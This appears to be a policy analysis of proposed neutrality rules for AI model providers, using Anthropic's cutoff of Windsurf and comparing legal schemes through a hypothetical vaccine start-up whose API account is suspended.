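The case for neutrality begins with Windsurf, a maker of coding software that nobody accused of misuse. Its tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. By April 2025 Windsurf was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, and OpenAI was discussing buying it for $3 billion. In early May, news reports said the two had reached a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would end the company's direct access to Claude models within five days.

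A spokesperson said Anthropic was saving its limited capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Both reasons may be true, since a company short of computing power will prefer customers it expects to keep. But Kaplan's remark shows that OpenAI's likely purchase of Windsurf was a large part of the decision.

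Ramzanali and Rajan also point to a conflict of interest, because Anthropic sold its own coding tool, Claude Code, which competed with Windsurf. Some frustrated Windsurf users moved to rival products. The deal with OpenAI then collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another coding company, Cognition, bought what was left. By November 2025 Windsurf offered Claude again, so Anthropic was apparently willing to supply Windsurf once OpenAI was no longer involved.

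In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. xAI, a competing AI developer, was a customer of Cursor, which was itself Anthropic's customer. Ramzanali and Rajan call this an abuse of Anthropic's role as a gatekeeper. That seems too strong on the facts they give, because Cursor kept its access and xAI had its own models. Windsurf is the better example, since a five-day deadline could have destroyed a smaller company.

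### A rule against unjust discrimination

Ramzanali and Rajan would bar model providers from "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. They borrowed the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which applied it to telephone companies. The rule would cover access, price, speed, reliability and limits on use. A provider could still charge more for faster service, as long as it offered the same terms to everyone in a similar position, including its own applications.

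Their sample statute would also bar a provider from reserving scarce computing power for companies it has invested in, charging customers for switching to a competitor, or using confidential information from a customer's app to build a rival product. A provider would have to publish its prices and its policies on refusing service.

Ramzanali and Rajan think such a law is necessary because so few companies sell the leading models. They cite estimates from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had half the market. A sceptic could reasonably read these figures as evidence of competition, because the leader lost its position within two years. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that even a temporary leader can ruin a start-up that depends on it. Windsurf's case supports this,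 although its users could also choose models from other companies.

The researchers would still let providers refuse terrorists and criminal groups, slow down spammers, and block floods of requests that would overwhelm the service. They would also allow exceptions for unlawful activity, adversary countries' AI efforts, and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. The sample statute lets providers turn away companies that are on government sanctions and security lists or are controlled by a foreign adversary. It takes its definition of control from the 2024 law aimed at TikTok, under which a 20% stake can be enough, so Anthropic could keep its ban on majority Chinese-owned customers.

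The clause on misuse is badly drafted. Under it, nothing in the law shall "be construed to require" a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this means a provider has no duty to stop misuse, but it does not clearly permit the provider to cut off a customer to stop it. Ramzanali and Rajan plainly intended to give that permission, and a legislator could fix the clause by writing that nothing in the law prevents a provider from protecting against such activity.

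Even a corrected clause would not cover some safety decisions. A company might use a model in a way that is legal and honest but the provider thinks is too dangerous, such as letting it control a weapon without human approval. The provider would then have to argue that refusing was reasonable, or that the customer was not similar to those it served. It would probably have a good argument if it had published the restriction and applied it to everyone, and a much weaker one if it had exempted a company it partly owned.

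### Would the rule have protected Windsurf?

Ramzanali and Rajan say it would. Claude Code and Windsurf were both coding tools that used Claude, and Anthropic cut off only the one it didn't own. But Anthropic could reply that a company about to join OpenAI was not in a similar position to an independent customer. OpenAI might have used the connection to study Claude, or Anthropic might have ended up giving scarce capacity to its main competitor. The sample statute lists several relationships that cannot justify special treatment, such as a provider's investment in a customer, but ownership by a rival is not among them, so a court would have to decide whether it could.

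The version published by the Brookings Institution, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026), argues more clearly that a provider should not be able to cut off a customer because it competes in other areas. Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. A law based on the article would protect Windsurf more reliably, but the article does not discuss safety exceptions. The law would need them, because a provider's competitor can also misuse a model.

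Reason's *The 'App Store Freedom Act' Would Be Bad for Freedom* (2026) objects that a bill aimed at Apple's and Google's app stores would apply without proof that a company dominates its market or has harmed competition, and would not let the company show that a restriction helps competition. The first objection also applies to Ramzanali and Rajan's statute, which has no size threshold and so would bind a new developer with ten customers as well as Anthropic. A threshold based on market share would fix that. The second objection is weaker here because their rule bans only unreasonable discrimination, so a provider could defend its reasons.

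Reason also argues that open access lets other companies profit from Apple's and Google's investment without paying for it. Model providers charge for every request, so this is less of a problem for them. They have more reason to worry about a rival training its own model on their answers.

Providers might also respond by restricting all customers equally. Suppose a provider blocks most questions about viruses but answers them for a few laboratories whose safety procedures it has checked. Customers denied the same access might then claim discrimination. The provider's lawyers might advise it to drop the exceptions, which would make the service less useful without making it much safer.

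### Neutrality bills in 2026

Neither Congress nor any state appears to have adopted a neutrality rule for AI models. The closest federal bill is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced in June 2026 after an earlier version failed to reach a vote in 2022. It would stop large platforms from unfairly limiting competitors' access to important features or enforcing their terms unfairly in ways that harm competition. Platforms could still act to prevent fraud and protect safety, but Apple says the bill would weaken security and privacy, according to MacRumors' *Apple Criticizes U.S. Antitrust Bill That Targets the App Store* (2026).

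The bill covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue and a very large American audience. Google would qualify, but Anthropic almost certainly would not, so the bill would not have helped Windsurf.

In California, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill to stop dominant platforms from favouring their own products. On the day he announced it, news broke that Apple had been blocking updates to apps from the AI coding companies Replit and Vibecode, according to Semafor's *California bill aims to help vibe coders*. *California bill targeting Big Tech self-preferencing gains industry support* reports that Apple said it was applying long-standing safety rules to everyone. Replit and Vibecode therefore depend on an app store as well as a model provider, and either supplier could cite safety while holding back a competitor.

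The European Union's Digital Markets Act already prohibits such favouritism. Ramzanali and Wheeler think its principles would suit AI models well, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services.

### A biology start-up under each scheme

Suppose a start-up in Boston with 15 employees is designing a flu vaccine. Its scientists use a model provider's API to ask which changes to the virus help it escape the immune system. Vaccine designers need this information, but it would also help someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. The provider's misuse filter flags dozens of their questions in a week, and the provider suspends the account.

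| Scheme | Who decides | On what evidence | What the start-up can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical contract today | The model provider | The filter's alerts, and perhaps a staff member's reading of the prompts | Appeal to the provider or try another model |
| Heim and colleagues | The government sets the rules and the compute provider applies them; the provider may also enforce its own terms | Identity, computing use and outside intelligence | Appeal, if the law provides for it |
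| Egan and Heim | The government, except that the compute provider stops unverified customers at the threshold | Identity, ownership and total computing use | Complete the checks or answer the government's concerns |
| Ramzanali and Rajan | The model provider first, then possibly an agency or court | The prompts, and how the provider treated similar customers | Complain or sue, if the final law allows it |

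The two screening schemes would probably never affect this start-up. If it also rented 64 H100 chips for a month to train its own small model, they would perform about 6 × 10²² calculations at 34% of peak speed, less than a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order. The compute provider would have no reason to investigate, and it would not see the questions that set off the model provider's filter.

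That spares an honest start-up paperwork, but it would also let a dishonest one train a dangerous biological model unnoticed. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some models that could help with biological weapons need little computing power, and they leave those to other safeguards. Heim and colleagues suggest that a future threshold could take account of biological training data. However, a compute provider can't currently check for such data without reading the customer's files.

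If the police had other evidence against the start-up, a law based on Heim and colleagues' plan would let the government order the compute provider to close the account. The start-up could then challenge that order as a decision by a public authority. Winning would not restore its access to the model provider's API, because that company made its own decision.

Under the neutrality rule, the start-up would first read the provider's published policy on refusing service. If the policy banned all detailed questions about how viruses escape immunity, and the provider enforced it against everyone, the start-up would probably lose. Its case would be much stronger if the provider owned part of another vaccine company and had let that company ask the same questions.

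The provider might answer that the other company had a biosafety officer and had passed an inspection. That distinction would be fair if the start-up could apply for the same inspection, but suspicious if only the provider's partners could. Either way, the start-up would struggle to prove its claim, because the provider holds the records of how it treated other customers. The sample statute does not require the provider to explain an individual suspension or review it by a deadline, so a company with a few months' funding could fail before a court saw those records.

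The filter might also have misclassified the questions, as Anthropic's system apparently did with Belo's activity. A mistake that could have happened to any customer is not obviously discrimination, so the start-up would probably have to rely on the provider's own appeal form.
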